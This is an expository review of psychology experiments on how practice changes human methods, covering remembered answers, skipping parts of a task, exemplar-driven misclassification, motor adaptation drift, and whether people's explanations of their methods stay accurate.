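Participants first memorised eight facts, one of which was that skydiving took place on Saturday at 5 p.m. and Monday at 4 p.m. They then learned that each sport had a fixed pattern. The second skydiving session always came two days later and one hour earlier, so if the first was on Friday at 3, the second was on Sunday at 2. Participants practised for several days, working out the second time from the first for some sports and the first from the second for others.

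They could answer by comparing the problem with the memorised example, recalling a stated rule such as "two days later, one hour earlier", using a production rule that no longer required recalling the stated rule, or remembering the answer to that problem. A production rule works in only one direction, so people who have one should be slower when a problem runs the other way. A remembered answer helps only if the same problem has come up before.

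In the second experiment, with 22 students over five days, the difference between directions emerged on about the third day, after about 64 uses of a rule. By the last day, people were 0.60 seconds slower in the reverse direction for rules they had only recently begun to reverse, but just 0.04 seconds slower for rules they had been reversing for longer. Repeated problems made up a quarter of the practice, and people solved them slightly faster than the others, in 7.74 seconds against 8.01. At the end, participants could not recall 37% of the examples they had started from but made errors on only 3% of the problems, so they were clearly no longer working out every answer from the original example.

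The advantage of repetition was larger in the third experiment, with 45 participants. For one group, half the problems for each rule were a single problem repeated. This group took about 7.7 seconds on repeated problems and 9.9 on the rest. But it got 9% of the non-repeated problems wrong, compared with 3.5% in a group that had practised without repeats. Some of these wrong answers were correct for the repeated problem about the same sport. Anderson and colleagues suggested that people had sometimes given the remembered answer without checking whether it fitted the problem.

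A third group had practised only repeated problems. On a final test containing only new problems, its members took 11.2 seconds, compared with 9.6 and 9.0 in the other groups. They also made more than twice as many errors, but error rates varied too much between people for that difference to be reliable.

Anderson and colleagues concluded that the four methods overlap and that their proportions change over time. People got faster even without repeated problems, so remembered answers can't account for all the improvement. Rules can't account for all of it either, because people were faster still on repeated problems. The researchers expected a remembered answer to work equally well in both directions, citing Rabinowitz and Goldberg's finding that people who had practised D + 3 = G were also quick to solve G − 3. But Rickard's participants gained little or nothing on reversed problems. If remembered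 answers can also work in only one direction, slower reverse answers are evidence of production rules only for problems that haven't been repeated. Anderson and colleagues recognised this, and in their second experiment reverse answers were slower for unrepeated problems too.

These participants had started from memorised examples, not from a procedure taught step by step. In 1996, Blessing and Anderson studied a case closer to classroom learning, in which people learned to skip steps in a task resembling algebra. Anderson and colleagues cite that work as part of the evidence that learners stop looking at examples and stop mentioning them when they think aloud.

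As in column addition, a pupil who leaves out a written step may only have combined it with another. A pupil who goes directly from 2x + 6 = 14 to x = 4 may have subtracted 6 and halved the 8 mentally, remembered the problem, or tried 4 and found that it worked. Giving the pupil a new equation with an awkward answer would distinguish these cases better than examining the written work.

### Leaving out part of the task

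Remembered answers are useful only when problems recur. In *The Role of Information Reduction in Skill Acquisition*, Haider and Frensch (1996) studied a shortcut that doesn't depend on remembering any particular problem, which they called information reduction. Participants checked whether strings such as M [4] R S T followed the alphabet. The 4 means that four letters are missing between M and R, so this string is correct. The experimenters put errors only in the first three symbols. Participants' times for strings of different lengths showed that, with practice, they began to limit their checking to those symbols.

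In *Eye movement during skill acquisition*, Haider and Frensch (1999) recorded where people looked. Their results suggested that participants ignored the extra letters at the level of perception, before considering what they meant.

Gaschler, Marewski and Frensch (2015), in *Once and for all*, asked whether people learn to skip letters separately for each string, as they learn individual answers in alphabet arithmetic. They put the letters that could be skipped first, as in C D E F G 4 L, so anyone reading left to right would reach them before the part that mattered. The instructions told participants to attend to the entire string because an error could occur anywhere, and some of the examples had errors among the early letters. During the four blocks of practice that followed, those letters never contained an error.

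Some strings appeared three times in each block, some appeared once, and others were new. The time people spent looking at the error-free letters fell at the same rate for all three kinds. If they had learned string by string, they should have kept checking the new strings in full. The 16 participants analysed stopped checking those letters at an estimated average of around trial 242 for frequent strings, 247 for infrequent ones and 263 for new ones, out of 426. The stopping point varied widely between people, but each person tended to stop at about the same point for every kind of string.

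For 11 of the 16, a sudden drop described the data better than a gradual curve. Haider and Frensch had described the change as gradual, but a group average can fall smoothly even if each member switches abruptly at a different time. Gaschler and colleagues concluded that people first notice the regularity without trying to, and then decide to use it.

Other evidence suggests that taking a shortcut is partly a choice. *Information reduction during skill acquisition* (Haider and Frensch, 1999) reports that telling some people to aim for accuracy and others for speed affected how much they left out. *Transferring control demands across incidental learning tasks* (Gaschler, Marewski and colleagues, 2014) describes visual search experiments by Touron and Hertzog. Most of the older participants had memorised the items well enough to answer from memory, but they kept searching the screen as instructed.

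### When the errors move

People were told to attend to the whole string, so they broke the instruction as soon as they stopped looking at some of the letters. Their answers didn't show this, because as long as the errors stayed in one place, they could skip the other letters and still be correct.

In the final block of the eye-tracking experiment, Gaschler and colleagues moved the error in half of the longer faulty strings to letters that had always been correct during practice. Skipping those letters had saved time without affecting the answers, but now anyone who skipped them would accept a faulty string as correct. Participants made this mistake at similar rates whether they had seen a string often or rarely. *Information Reduction as Item-general Strategy Change* (Gaschler, 2009) reports the same result.

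The test shows that people carried the shortcut into a situation where it failed. The computer did not make the sound that normally followed a wrong answer after these mistakes, so the test does not show how soon people would have dropped the shortcut if they had learned of them.

A related experiment suggests that some people would have kept the shortcut. Gaschler and Frensch (2009), in *When vaccinating against information reduction works and when it does not work*, tried to prevent it by including errors in the less relevant letters during practice. People adopted it even when it led them to make many mistakes. Gaschler and colleagues explain that fewer people broke the instruction by adopting the shortcut when it caused more mistakes, but those who did tended to use it on every string from then on, rather than checking some of the time.

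How far people abandon a calculation seems to depend heavily on how often the same problems return. Rickard's participants almost stopped calculating when 12 problems were repeated 90 times. In the second experiment by Anderson and colleagues, repeats made up only a quarter of the practice and saved people about a quarter of a second. People often return to the taught calculation when they meet a new problem, so new problems can reveal that someone has been relying on remembered answers. New problems won't reveal a habit of skipping part of the task, because people apply that habit to new material too. To find it, a teacher or supervisor would have to watch where people look, or put an error where they have stopped checking.

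## Can practice make people break a rule they were taught and still know?

Participants in Haider and Frensch's letter task found a shortcut that saved effort, and many of them probably chose to use it. But people can also break a rule while trying to follow it. Practice can lead them to sort pictures wrongly under a simple rule with no exceptions, even when the rule is on a sheet of paper in front of them. Practice can also make their movements miss a target even though they keep aiming where the experimenter told them to.

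### Builders and diggers

In 1991 the psychologists Scott Allen and Lee Brooks invented cartoon animals that either built or dug their homes. Noelle's *On the Normativity of Failing to Recall Valid Advice* describes their first experiment. The animals differed in body shape, leg length, neck length, number of legs and whether they had spots. Participants learned a rule for telling builders from diggers. For example, an animal is a builder if it has at least two of three features (an angular body, spots and long legs), and otherwise it is a digger. The rule had no exceptions, and neck length and the number of legs didn't matter.

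Participants then practised on eight animals, classifying each one five times. After each answer, two slides showed how the animal made its home. Next, participants took a test without feedback, which mixed eight new animals with the practised ones.

Each new animal was the twin of a practised one, differing only in whether it had spots. For example, a practised animal with an angular body, spots and short legs is a builder. Its twin without spots has only one of the three builder features, so it is a digger. This twin is a conflicting animal, because it looks like a practised animal from the opposite category. If the practised animal had long legs instead, its twin would still be a builder, and so would be a matching animal. Half of the new animals were conflicting and half were matching.

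Participants classified about 80% of the matching animals correctly, but only about 55% of the conflicting ones. They also took much longer on the conflicting animals they got right.

The rule alone can't explain this gap, because it depends on three features of the animal on the screen and not on which animals the participant has seen before. Someone who used only the rule would sometimes miscount or misread a feature, but those mistakes should affect matching and conflicting animals equally. Allen and Brooks concluded that a new animal reminded people of its twin, and that they often gave the twin's category instead of applying the rule. In the terms of instance theory, they were remembering the answer for a different animal.

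Participants still remembered the rule. Allen's (1990) doctoral thesis, *Episodic Specialization of Classification Rules*, reports that they usually noticed their mistakes at once, which would have been hard without some way of checking their answers. They also classified many conflicting animals correctly, whereas someone who always copied the twin would have got them all wrong. Stressing accuracy made people much slower but didn't remove the effect. They had some control over the effect, because they could rely less on resemblance when it pointed to the wrong category for nearly every animal.

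### Are the conflicting animals simply harder?

The assumption that slips should affect both kinds of animal equally is doubtful. Changing only the spots changes an animal's category only if its body and legs indicate different categories, as an angular body and short legs do. A participant therefore has to look at all three features of every conflicting animal, while the body and legs of a matching animal agree and are enough to classify it. A hurried participant who looked only at the body and legs, and guessed when they disagreed, would classify all the matching animals and about half of the conflicting ones correctly without remembering any particular animal.

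Allen and Brooks had some evidence against this explanation. When they described the animals in lists of words instead of drawing them, the effect almost disappeared, although participants still had to count the same features. But features may be easier to find in a list, so the comparison isn't decisive.

Thibaut and Gelaes tested the problem directly in *Exemplar Effects in the Context of a Categorization Rule*. They used similar animals, drawn for a 1993 study by Regehr and Brooks, and left the rule in view on a sheet of paper throughout. They also changed the order of the features in the rule so that matching animals no longer needed fewer checks, and then compared only animals that required all three checks. The 24 students misclassified 10% of the conflicting animals and 6% of the matching ones, which is not a reliable difference. When the analysis included the easier animals again,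 the error rates were 16% and 3%, a reliable difference. So at least part of the effect in earlier studies could have come from some animals being harder to classify than others.

In a second experiment, each new animal differed from its twin in body shape instead of spots. Rounding off an angular body changes a drawing less than removing its spots, and a separate group of ten people chose the altered body as the closer likeness about 76% of the time. With these closer twins, 20 students misclassified 45% of the conflicting animals and 3% of the matching ones, again counting only animals that required all three checks. Unequal difficulty can't explain this gap, because the practised animals needed the same checks and showed no such gap. Practice on one animal can therefore make people misclassify another, provided the two look very much alike.

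### Is it reasonable to rely on a similar case?

Noelle asked whether these errors might come from using memory well. Teachers' rules are often approximate, have exceptions that nobody mentions, or are wrong, whereas things that look alike usually belong to the same category. Even a learner who trusts the teacher completely has reason to recall similar, recent and frequent experiences, because those are the memories people most often need.

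To test the argument about memory, Noelle used a model that Anderson and Milson had published in 1989. It calculates a need probability for each memory, which is the chance that the memory will be useful now:

P(A | H and Q) = P(A | H) × ∏ P(i | A) / P(i)

Here A means that the memory is needed, H is the record of when the person retrieved it, and Q is the present situation, made up of features i. The first term on the right is high for a memory the person has used often and recently, much like base-level activation in ACT-R. The product is high for a memory that resembles what the person is looking at.

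The simulated learner first stored the rule as a single memory and retrieved it ten times, to represent a period of study. It then stored each practised animal as a memory with a category attached. To classify an animal, it retrieved the memory with the highest need probability, which could be the rule or a practised animal, and answered with the category that memory supplied. The rule always supplied the right category.

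With this supposedly optimal memory unmodified, the program always followed the rule, so unlike people it made no errors. When Noelle had the program choose memories at random in proportion to their need probabilities, it misclassified 12% of the conflicting animals, compared with 45% for people. Giving more weight to resemblance made the program rely on the practised animals and hardly ever use the rule, even early in training.

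Noelle got close to the human figure by adding rehearsal. The program kept its four most recently retrieved memories in a buffer, and at each step each had a 0.2 chance of being retrieved again. Each extra retrieval counted as a use and raised that memory's need probability. The rule had a higher need probability than the practised animals through much of the training, but by the test theirs were higher, and the error rate on conflicting animals was 42%.

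The model also accounts for the word-list results. A verbal rule shares no pictorial features with a drawing, so a drawing can remind people of a similar drawing more easily than of the rule. When Noelle let the features in the rule match those of the animal, as they do when both are in words, the rule remained easier to recall than a similar animal, even with rehearsal.

Rehearsal isn't part of the argument that memory is optimal, as Anderson admitted when he first added it to explain other results. Noelle's simulation therefore supports only the narrower claim that a memory suited to everyday life, combined with a tendency to go over recent events, would produce about as many errors as people make. The model also omits the effort of applying the rule. The program has the answer once it retrieves the rule, whereas a person still has to inspect the animal. That effort may be another reason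 people settle for the answer that a similar animal brings to mind. Noelle's account can be tested, because it predicts that anything that hinders rehearsal should reduce the errors.

### How general is the effect?

Regehr and Brooks found in 1993 that the effect depended on how distinctive the animals were. In their drawings, no two round bodies looked alike, and each animal's parts combined into a recognisable individual. The effect disappeared when the parts didn't form a distinctive whole, or when the new animals had different necks and tails from their twins. Lacroix, Giguère and Larochelle (2005) found an effect with interchangeable parts, but it was small. In one of their experiments, people misclassified 7% of the conflicting animals and 3% of the practised twins, and the errors became rarer with more trials. Thibaut and Gelaes point out that Lacroix and colleagues hadn't ruled out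 unequal difficulty either.

The effect also appears without a distinctive whole animal. Thibaut and Gelaes also showed the body, legs, head, tail and markings separately, scattered across the screen in a new arrangement each time. The 47 participants still made more errors on conflicting animals (32%) than on non-conflicting ones (17%). Seeing exactly the same legs or tail again seems to be enough to remind people of the category that went with them.

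The choice of rule raises another doubt. Hahn, Prat-Sala and Pothos (2002), in *How Similarity Affects the Ease of Rule Application*, argue that a rule of the form "at least two of these three" is itself a test of resemblance, because applying it amounts to imagining an animal with all three features and asking whether the new one is close enough. Such a rule might encourage people to think in terms of resemblance generally. Hahn and colleagues therefore used rules that required every listed feature, and varied resemblance only in features irrelevant to the rule. Participants judged whether geometric figures were "good objects" after seeing 12 examples.

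When the rule required only one feature, resemblance to the examples had no reliable effect on errors. When it required three, people wrongly rejected about 4.6% of the good objects that closely resembled an example and 6.1% of those that didn't. They were also slower to accept the less similar ones, by 110 milliseconds in the first block of the test and 37 in the last. These effects are much smaller than those Allen and Brooks found. They show that irrelevant resemblance can affect how people apply a strict rule, but not that it often makes them break one.

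The same group, with Brumby, found similar effects in four further experiments and concluded that people can't choose to switch off the influence of similarity (Hahn, Prat-Sala and colleagues, 2010, *Exemplar similarity and rule application*). Feedback didn't remove it. In *Ignore Similarity If You Can* (2017), people who received no feedback accepted a good object 62 milliseconds faster when it resembled the examples. For people who were told after every answer whether it was right, the difference was 114 milliseconds.

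This is hard to reconcile with theories in which people learn to use whichever method works best. *Ignore Similarity If You Can* tested an ACT-R model that could answer by retrieving either the rule or a similar example. Without feedback, the model roughly matched people's overall error rate and the effect on their response times if it used examples on 10% of trials. With feedback, it learned to use examples less because they led to mistakes, and the difference in response times shrank to 34 milliseconds. People in this task evidently weren't just choosing between two methods by past success. Resemblance may have affected them while they were applying the rule, so they could be accurate and still be influenced by it.

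A later experiment with 190 undergraduates looked for this in individuals. The students classified animals like those of Regehr and Brooks, again with the rule in view. Some practised on eight animals, five or thirty times each, and others on twenty animals, two or twelve times each. The new animals were either close twins of practised animals, differing in body shape, or less close twins, differing in spots. The error rate was higher for conflicting animals than for matching ones, by 38 percentage points with close twins and 12 points with less close twins. The gap was also larger after practice on eight animals than after two rounds with twenty.

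Many participants were clearly using the rule and were still affected by the practised animals. Of the 190 participants, 118 classified at least three of the four conflicting animals correctly, which they could not have done by copying the twins. They took an average of 1,655 milliseconds to classify a conflicting animal correctly, compared with 1,331 for a matching one. Even the 68 people who made no mistakes on conflicting animals were slower on them. Unequal difficulty could explain part of this delay, since a conflicting animal never has all three features pointing the same way, but it can't explain all of it. Among participants who saw close twins, new animals took longer than practised ones, and this difference was greater for the conflicting animals, even though they required no more checking than their practised twins.

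The experiment showed no consistent shift from the rule to remembered animals. The practised animals already influenced people's answers after 40 trials. Further practice with the same eight strengthened some signs of this influence, but people still classified more than half of the conflicting animals correctly. Rickard's participants, by contrast, had almost stopped calculating by the end of practice. The difference makes sense if people remember an answer mainly when they think they have seen the problem before. *On the rules-to-episodes transition in classification*, another doctoral thesis, reports that people kept using rules for new items they believed were new, but sometimes mistook new items for old ones. If so, a person could intend to use memory only for familiar animals and still misclassify a new one.

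A wrong answer on a conflicting animal is a rule violation under the definitions used for drift. At the start of practice, participants had no animals to remember and could answer correctly only by using the rule. After practice, some of their answers broke it. But more practice doesn't steadily increase the number of violations. That number depends a good deal on how well people remember particular animals and how closely a new one resembles them.

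### Aiming away from the target

In Mazzoni and Krakauer's study of movement, *An Implicit Plan Overrides an Explicit Strategy during Visuomotor Adaptation* (2006), people pointed with the wrist to move a cursor from the centre of a screen to one of eight circles, spaced 45 degrees apart in a ring. After they had practised normally, the computer began rotating the cursor's path 45 degrees counterclockwise, so that a movement towards the top circle sent the cursor to the next circle on the left.

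People normally adapt to such a rotation over many movements. Mazzoni and Krakauer let one group make two movements under the rotation, both of which missed by about 45 degrees, and then told them to cancel it by aiming at the next circle clockwise from the target. If the target was at the top, they should aim at the circle to the upper right, and the rotation would bring the cursor back to the top.

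The advice immediately cut errors to almost nothing. But as participants kept following it, their errors grew again, with the cursor drifting clockwise from the target towards the circle they were aiming at. They found this frustrating and couldn't explain it.

Mazzoni and Krakauer then told participants to stop using the strategy and aim straight at the target while the rotation was still on. Someone who had not adapted would have missed by 45 degrees, but participants missed by only 19 on average. Their movements still went too far clockwise after the experimenters switched the rotation off and told them it was off. These aftereffects show that the relationship between the intended direction and the actual movement had changed. In a separate control, the same people practised aiming at the neighbouring circle without any rotation. When they went back to aiming at the target, they were accurate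 within one movement.

Compiling the instruction into a production rule would not explain these results. A compiled version of "aim at the neighbouring circle" would produce the same aim more quickly, and the cursor would still land on the target. The control also shows that practising the aim does not by itself cause an aftereffect. Over the first 24 movements, the instructed group adapted at about the same rate as a group that had received no advice. The drift comes from implicit adaptation, a parallel learning process that adjusts movements while the person follows the instruction.

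### Two errors in one movement

Implicit adaptation causes trouble here because a single movement can be right in one sense and wrong in another. Taylor and Ivry (2011), in *Flexible Cognitive Strategies during Motor Learning*, distinguish two errors:

- Target error is the angle between the cursor and the target.
- Aiming error is the angle between the cursor and the place where the person aimed.

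On the first movement after the advice, the cursor lands on the target, so the target error is zero. The aiming error is 45 degrees, because the person aimed at a different circle. Mazzoni and Krakauer proposed that the brain predicts where the cursor will go from the commands it sends to the muscles, and corrects later movements when the prediction is wrong. This correction pushes the hand further clockwise, which moves the cursor closer to where the person aimed and away from the target.

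A short calculation shows how this leads to drift. Let x be the amount of implicit adaptation in degrees, starting at zero. If the person keeps aiming 45 degrees clockwise of the target, the cursor lands x degrees clockwise of it, so x is also the drift. The gap between aim and cursor is then 45 − x. Suppose that each movement corrects 2% of that gap, a rate Taylor and Ivry used in their simulations, and that the person forgets none of the correction:

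xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + 0.02(45 − xₙ)

The gap shrinks to 98% of its previous size each time, so after n movements the drift is:

xₙ = 45(1 − 0.98ⁿ)

The drift is 0.9 degrees after one movement, about 8 after ten and about 29 after fifty. If target error drove the adaptation instead, there would be no drift, because the advice removes that error before adaptation begins. People do drift, which is evidence that aiming error matters.

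The simple formula goes wrong over longer periods. It predicts that drift will continue until the cursor reaches the circle at which the person is aiming, 45 degrees from the target. Taylor and Ivry tested this by having 30 people make 320 movements with the strategy, nearly four times as many as in the original experiment. They also varied whether people could see the circles that marked where to aim:

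| Aiming circles | Largest drift | Error at the end | Aftereffect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always visible | 14.8° | 0.3° | 19.2° |
| Disappeared when the hand moved | 10.0° | 5.9° | 10.4° |
| Absent | 3.2° | 1.0° | 6.8° |

Without a circle to mark the aim, people drifted much less. Taylor and Ivry suggest that the brain then has only a vague idea of where the person aimed, and so underestimates the aiming error. Once the rotation was off, the aftereffect faded at similar rates in all three groups. This counts against another explanation they considered, that people without the circles simply adapted more slowly, because their aftereffect should then have faded more slowly too.

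People who could always see the circles drifted furthest, peaking after roughly 64 movements, and then improved until the cursor was back on target. They had the largest aftereffect when the rotation ended, so their adaptation hadn't gone away. Taylor and Ivry concluded that people had changed their aim to compensate for it. In their model, implicit adaptation responds to the aiming error, while the person adjusts the strategy in response to the target error. If a person aims s degrees away from the target and has x degrees of adaptation, the cursor misses the target by s + x − 45 degrees. With 19 degrees of adaptation, the person has to aim about 26 degrees away, instead of 45, to hit it.

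Two of the ten people in this group changed abruptly, as if they had suddenly decided to aim elsewhere, while the other eight improved more gradually. Taylor and Ivry didn't measure where people were aiming during the task, so they inferred the change of aim from the cursor, the aftereffect and what a few participants said afterwards.

### How aiming and adaptation combine

If implicit adaptation responded only to aiming error, a person's strategy would make no difference to it. Albert, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Competition between parallel sensorimotor learning systems*, a group that includes Krakauer, argue that in many tasks it responds to target error instead. Deliberate aiming then leaves less error for implicit adaptation to correct. After long practice, when learning and forgetting balance, their model gives:

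implicit adaptation = g × (rotation − aim)

Here, aim is the angle by which people deliberately point away from the target, and g is a constant that depends on how strongly they respond to errors and how well they retain the corrections. If aiming error alone drove adaptation, the formula would be g × rotation, wherever people deliberately aimed.

Albert and colleagues compared these formulas with data from several experiments. In one, by Neville and Cressman, people faced rotations of 20, 40 or 60 degrees and chose their own aim. Implicit adaptation was about 10 degrees in every group. The groups with larger rotations aimed further from the target, so the difference between rotation and aim was similar across groups. In a new experiment, 37 people faced a rotation that rose to 60 degrees in steps of 15. They increased their aim by less at each step, and implicit adaptation grew with the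 rotation. Both results fit the formula that includes aim.

One weakness is that the researchers calculated aim by subtracting implicit adaptation from the total change in movement. Any error in measuring implicit adaptation would therefore produce an opposite error in aim, which could make the two seem to compete. Albert and colleagues repeated the analysis using total change instead of aim and got nearly identical predictions.

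But their formula can't explain the drift that Mazzoni and Krakauer found. From the start, those participants aimed 45 degrees away from the target, so rotation minus aim was zero and they should not have adapted. Albert and colleagues propose that people adapted to two errors in that task, because they could see both the target and the circle they were aiming at. At first there is only the aiming error, but as the cursor drifts, a target error appears and drives adaptation in the opposite direction.

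The earlier calculation needs only one more term to include this. If each movement corrects 2% of both errors, and people again forget nothing, then:

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + 0.02(45 − xₙ) − 0.02xₙ

This gives a drift of 22.5(1 − 0.96ⁿ) degrees, which levels off halfway between the target and the aim:

| Movements | Drift from aiming error alone | Drift from both errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9° | 0.9° |
| 10 | 8.2° | 7.5° |
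| 40 | 24.9° | 18.1° |
| 80 | 36.1° | 21.6° |

The two versions are almost the same at first and diverge later. Similarly, in the 2006 data, the groups with and without the strategy began adapting at similar rates, but the strategy group ended up adapting less. Mazzoni and Krakauer had suggested that people became uneasy as their accuracy fell and perhaps tried other strategies. Albert and colleagues think this unlikely. When the experimenters told participants to stop aiming at the neighbouring circle, the direction of their movements changed by 47.8 degrees, so they had apparently still been following the instruction and aiming about 45 degrees away from the target, even while the cursor missed it.

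Opposing errors can limit the drift, but they can't bring the cursor all the way back if the aim stays fixed, because the aiming error would still push it off target. The people in Taylor and Ivry's experiment who returned to the target after 320 movements must therefore have changed their aim as well, so they were no longer using the method they had learned.

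## Do people's explanations keep up when their method changes?

Mazzoni and Krakauer's participants could see the cursor moving away from the target but couldn't explain why. In Taylor and Ivry's longer experiment, a few people could say something afterwards about how they had changed their aim. People can evidently describe some changes in their methods but not others, and what they say also depends on the question they are asked.

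A person can answer "How is this done?" by reciting an instruction learned years ago. In ACT-R, that instruction can stay in memory after the person has stopped following it. To answer "How did you do it just now?" correctly, the person has to remember what happened or work it out from the remaining evidence. Psychologists call an account of the task in general a generic description and an account of one occasion an episodic description.

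When a person's method changes, they might keep giving the same generic description while remembering less and less about each performance. They might describe the old method for a while and then switch to describing the new one. Or they might be unable to describe their method accurately.

### What golfers remember of a putt

In 2001 Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr asked expert and novice golfers to describe putting in general and a putt they had just taken. The experts gave fuller general accounts than the novices but recalled less about the specific putt. According to Arsal, Eccles and Ericsson in *Cognitive Mediation of Putting*, the golfers took at least 70 putts before the experimenters asked about the last one. They had to imagine that a friend had just walked into the room, and describe the putt in enough detail for the friend to repeat it. Experts wrote down 5.56 steps on average. Novices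 listed about two more steps than experts on the mechanics of the stroke, such as the position of the hands.

Beilock and Carr concluded that experts putt from procedural knowledge without attending to each step, and so have little to recall afterwards. In a second experiment that supported this, some golfers used a "funny putter" with an S-shaped shaft and odd weighting. Experienced golfers putted less accurately with it and remembered more about what they had done. Novices gave similar descriptions with either putter. So the experts could describe a putt in detail when something forced them to attend to it.

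The same loss of memory occurs outside sport. *When Paying Attention Becomes Counterproductive* (Beilock, Carr and colleagues, 2002) cites an experiment by Fisk and Schneider in which people searched lists of words for members of a category. With practice, they became better at finding the targets but worse at recognising the other words they had looked through.

Arsal and colleagues doubt that the descriptions Beilock and Carr collected show what golfers remember. Someone describing a putt so that a friend can copy it is giving instructions, which can come from general knowledge. One expert described looking up at the putt, placing the putter behind the ball, swinging, and then looking up at the target. An onlooker could have written the same list, and the expert would probably have written it about any other putt. If so, a question meant to elicit an episodic description elicited a generic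 one. The golfers may also have forgotten some details before they started writing.

Arsal and colleagues had 52 golfers say their thoughts aloud while putting. The more skilled half voiced 5.97 relevant thoughts per putt, compared with 4.08 for the less skilled half. The skilled players voiced about twice as many thoughts about strategy, such as how far away the hole was or how hard to hit the ball. Both groups voiced fewer than one thought per putt about the mechanics of the stroke, and they didn't reliably differ on this. Skilled players said more about longer putts and less when they repeated a putt from the same spot.

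These results are strong evidence that skilled golfers think while they prepare a putt, but weaker evidence against Beilock and Carr's claim about the stroke itself. The less skilled players had been golfing for nearly six years on average, so they may already have stopped attending to the mechanics, whereas Beilock and Carr's novices were close to beginners. But repetition may have exaggerated the experts' poor recall in Beilock and Carr's first experiment, where every putt was from the same place. In the later study, skilled players said less after repeating a putt just once.

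Neither experiment shows that experts putt differently from the way they describe. A golfer who no longer notices the backswing still makes one, so poor recall is not a sign that the method has changed, although it would make a change harder for the golfer to notice.

### When describing a skill disturbs it

In 2008 Kristin Flegal and Michael Anderson reported that describing a putt could make better players worse at it. Chauvel, Maquestiaux and colleagues (2012) describe the procedure in *Novice motor performance*. Eighty golfers practised a 183-centimetre putt until they had holed it three times in a row. Half of them then spent five minutes describing what they remembered of the putt, while the rest did an unrelated verbal task. Afterwards everyone tried to hole three in a row again.

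Among the better players, those who had described the putt needed twice as many attempts as those who hadn't. Describing it had no reliable effect on the weaker players. The better players averaged 42.5 strokes over nine holes and the weaker players 54.6, so neither group was close to professional standard.

Flegal and Anderson suggested two explanations. The effort of recalling facts about the putt might temporarily interfere with the procedure that controls it. Or players might keep attending to the parts of the stroke they had put into words.

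Earlier work makes the attention-based explanation plausible. Beilock and colleagues asked 21 experienced golfers to say "stop" at the moment the club finished its follow-through. Their balls came to rest 19.4 centimetres from the target on average, compared with 13.7 when the golfers listened for a particular tone instead. In a second experiment, experienced footballers dribbled through a slalom. With their stronger foot, they did better when distracted than when attending to the movement, but with their weaker foot they did better when attending. So attending to a movement can help a person with one skill and hinder them with another they have practised more.

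Chauvel and colleagues tested whether describing their putting would be harmless, or even helpful, to novices. They taught 80 people who had never played golf to putt. Half started close to the hole and moved back, so they rarely missed and had little reason to think about technique. The other half started far away and moved closer, missing about half their putts. In earlier experiments, missing this often had led learners to try out ideas about how to putt and build up declarative knowledge. After 160 putts, half of each group spent three minutes writing about what they had attended to, and then everyone took 40 putts from a new distance.

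Writing a description of the skill had no reliable effect on the people who had rarely missed, but it did affect those who had missed often. Among these, the people who wrote nothing holed 5.5 more putts out of 40 at the new, shorter distance, while those who wrote a description improved by only 2.5, which was not a reliable gain. If describing a skill interfered only with procedural knowledge, it should have done the most harm to the people who had rarely missed. Chauvel and colleagues concluded that it alters declarative knowledge and leaves procedural knowledge alone. That is hard to reconcile with Flegal and Anderson's view that it disrupts the procedure, so the reason for the harm remains unclear.

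The University of Michigan's *Overthinking and motor skills*, a summary for the public, suggests that overthinking may be one reason people who teach a skill often can't perform it as well as they would like. The experiment is only indirect evidence for this, because it measured how five minutes of describing the skill affected the next few putts, not the effect of years of teaching.

Researchers who study people's explanations may change a skill if they keep stopping people to ask for a full description of it. Shorter reports seem safer. In an experiment by Arsal and colleagues, thinking aloud made golfers slower, but they holed about as many putts as when they were silent.

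### Children who used a shortcut before reporting it

To find out whether an explanation is out of date, a researcher needs evidence of the method that doesn't depend on what the person says. Siegler and Stern (1998), in *Conscious and unconscious strategy discoveries*, got this evidence by timing children on problems such as 18 + 5 − 5. A child can add 5 to 18 and then subtract 5 from 23, or see that the fives cancel and answer 18. The shortcut is a change of method because it gives the right answer without the intermediate sum.

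Siegler (2006), in *From Unconscious to Conscious Insights*, describes the experiment in detail. German second graders solved problems once a week for eight weeks, and after each problem the experimenter asked how they had done it. Of the 39 children tested, 31 did not use the shortcut in the first session, and these continued. Siegler and Stern also watched videotapes for signs of calculation, such as counting on fingers. They classified most answers by combining the time taken with the child's account:

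| Time to answer | Child's account | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds or more | Added and subtracted | Computation |
| 4 seconds or less, no visible calculation | Added and subtracted | Unconscious shortcut |
| 4 seconds or less, no visible calculation | Did not add or subtract | Shortcut |
| More than 4 seconds | Used the shortcut | Computation/shortcut |

Some of the children's shortcuts were unconscious, meaning that they answered faster than they could add and subtract but said that they had added and subtracted. Almost 90% of the children used the shortcut unconsciously before they first reported using it. The change of method was abrupt, with children averaging 12 seconds on the three problems before their first unconscious shortcut and under 3 seconds on the problem where they first used it.

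The children's accounts were soon accurate again, with 80% of them reporting the shortcut within five problems of first using it. The delay was shorter for a group whose problems in four of the sessions could all be solved with the shortcut. On the three problems just before they first reported it, children in this group used the shortcut unconsciously 80% of the time, compared with 9% over the whole experiment.

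The children didn't use the shortcut consistently even after they could report it. When they came back a week later, fewer than 35% used it on each of the first four problems, though more than 90% were using it again by the end of that session. The group that had practised only on suitable problems was also more likely to use the shortcut where it didn't work, such as on problems of the form A + B + B.

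Calling the shortcut "unconscious" assumes that the children gave the wrong account because they were unaware of using it. A child might notice that the fives cancel but say "I added and subtracted" because teachers expect that. Response times can't rule this out. Most of the children described the shortcut a few problems later, so they had the words for it, but in the meantime they might have gained confidence that it was allowed rather than become aware of it. In either case, their explanations briefly didn't match what they had done.

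Siegler explains the delay with a computer model called SCADS*, which he built with Araya. In the model, a child can describe a method only when this quantity passes a threshold:

verbalization activation = number of uses × average time per use

Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold is 10. Adding and subtracting takes 12 seconds, so a child can describe it after using it once. The shortcut takes about 3 seconds, so the child must use it four times to pass the threshold (4 × 3 = 12). The model thus implies that the faster a method is, the more times people must use it before they can report it. But Siegler and Araya designed the model to reproduce this experiment, so the match is not independent evidence that reports depend on such a threshold.

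The SCADS* model also suggests that the children's mistaken accounts were partly right. The simulated child first uses the shortcut partway through a calculation, when it notices that the last two numbers cancel and stops calculating. With practice, it stops earlier and earlier. A real child who said "I added and subtracted" might have been describing a calculation they had started but not finished.

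### Skilled people without an accurate account

Typists are a more lasting example of skill without the matching knowledge. *What skilled typists don't know about the QWERTY keyboard* (Snyder, Ashitaka and colleagues, 2013) reports four experiments on what typists can state about the layout of the keys. Gordon Logan, who proposed instance theory, was a co-author. When skilled typists filled in a blank keyboard on paper, they put only 57% of the letters in the right place. When asked to locate one key at a time, they were right 79% of the time. In normal typing, they hit the correct key 94% of the time.

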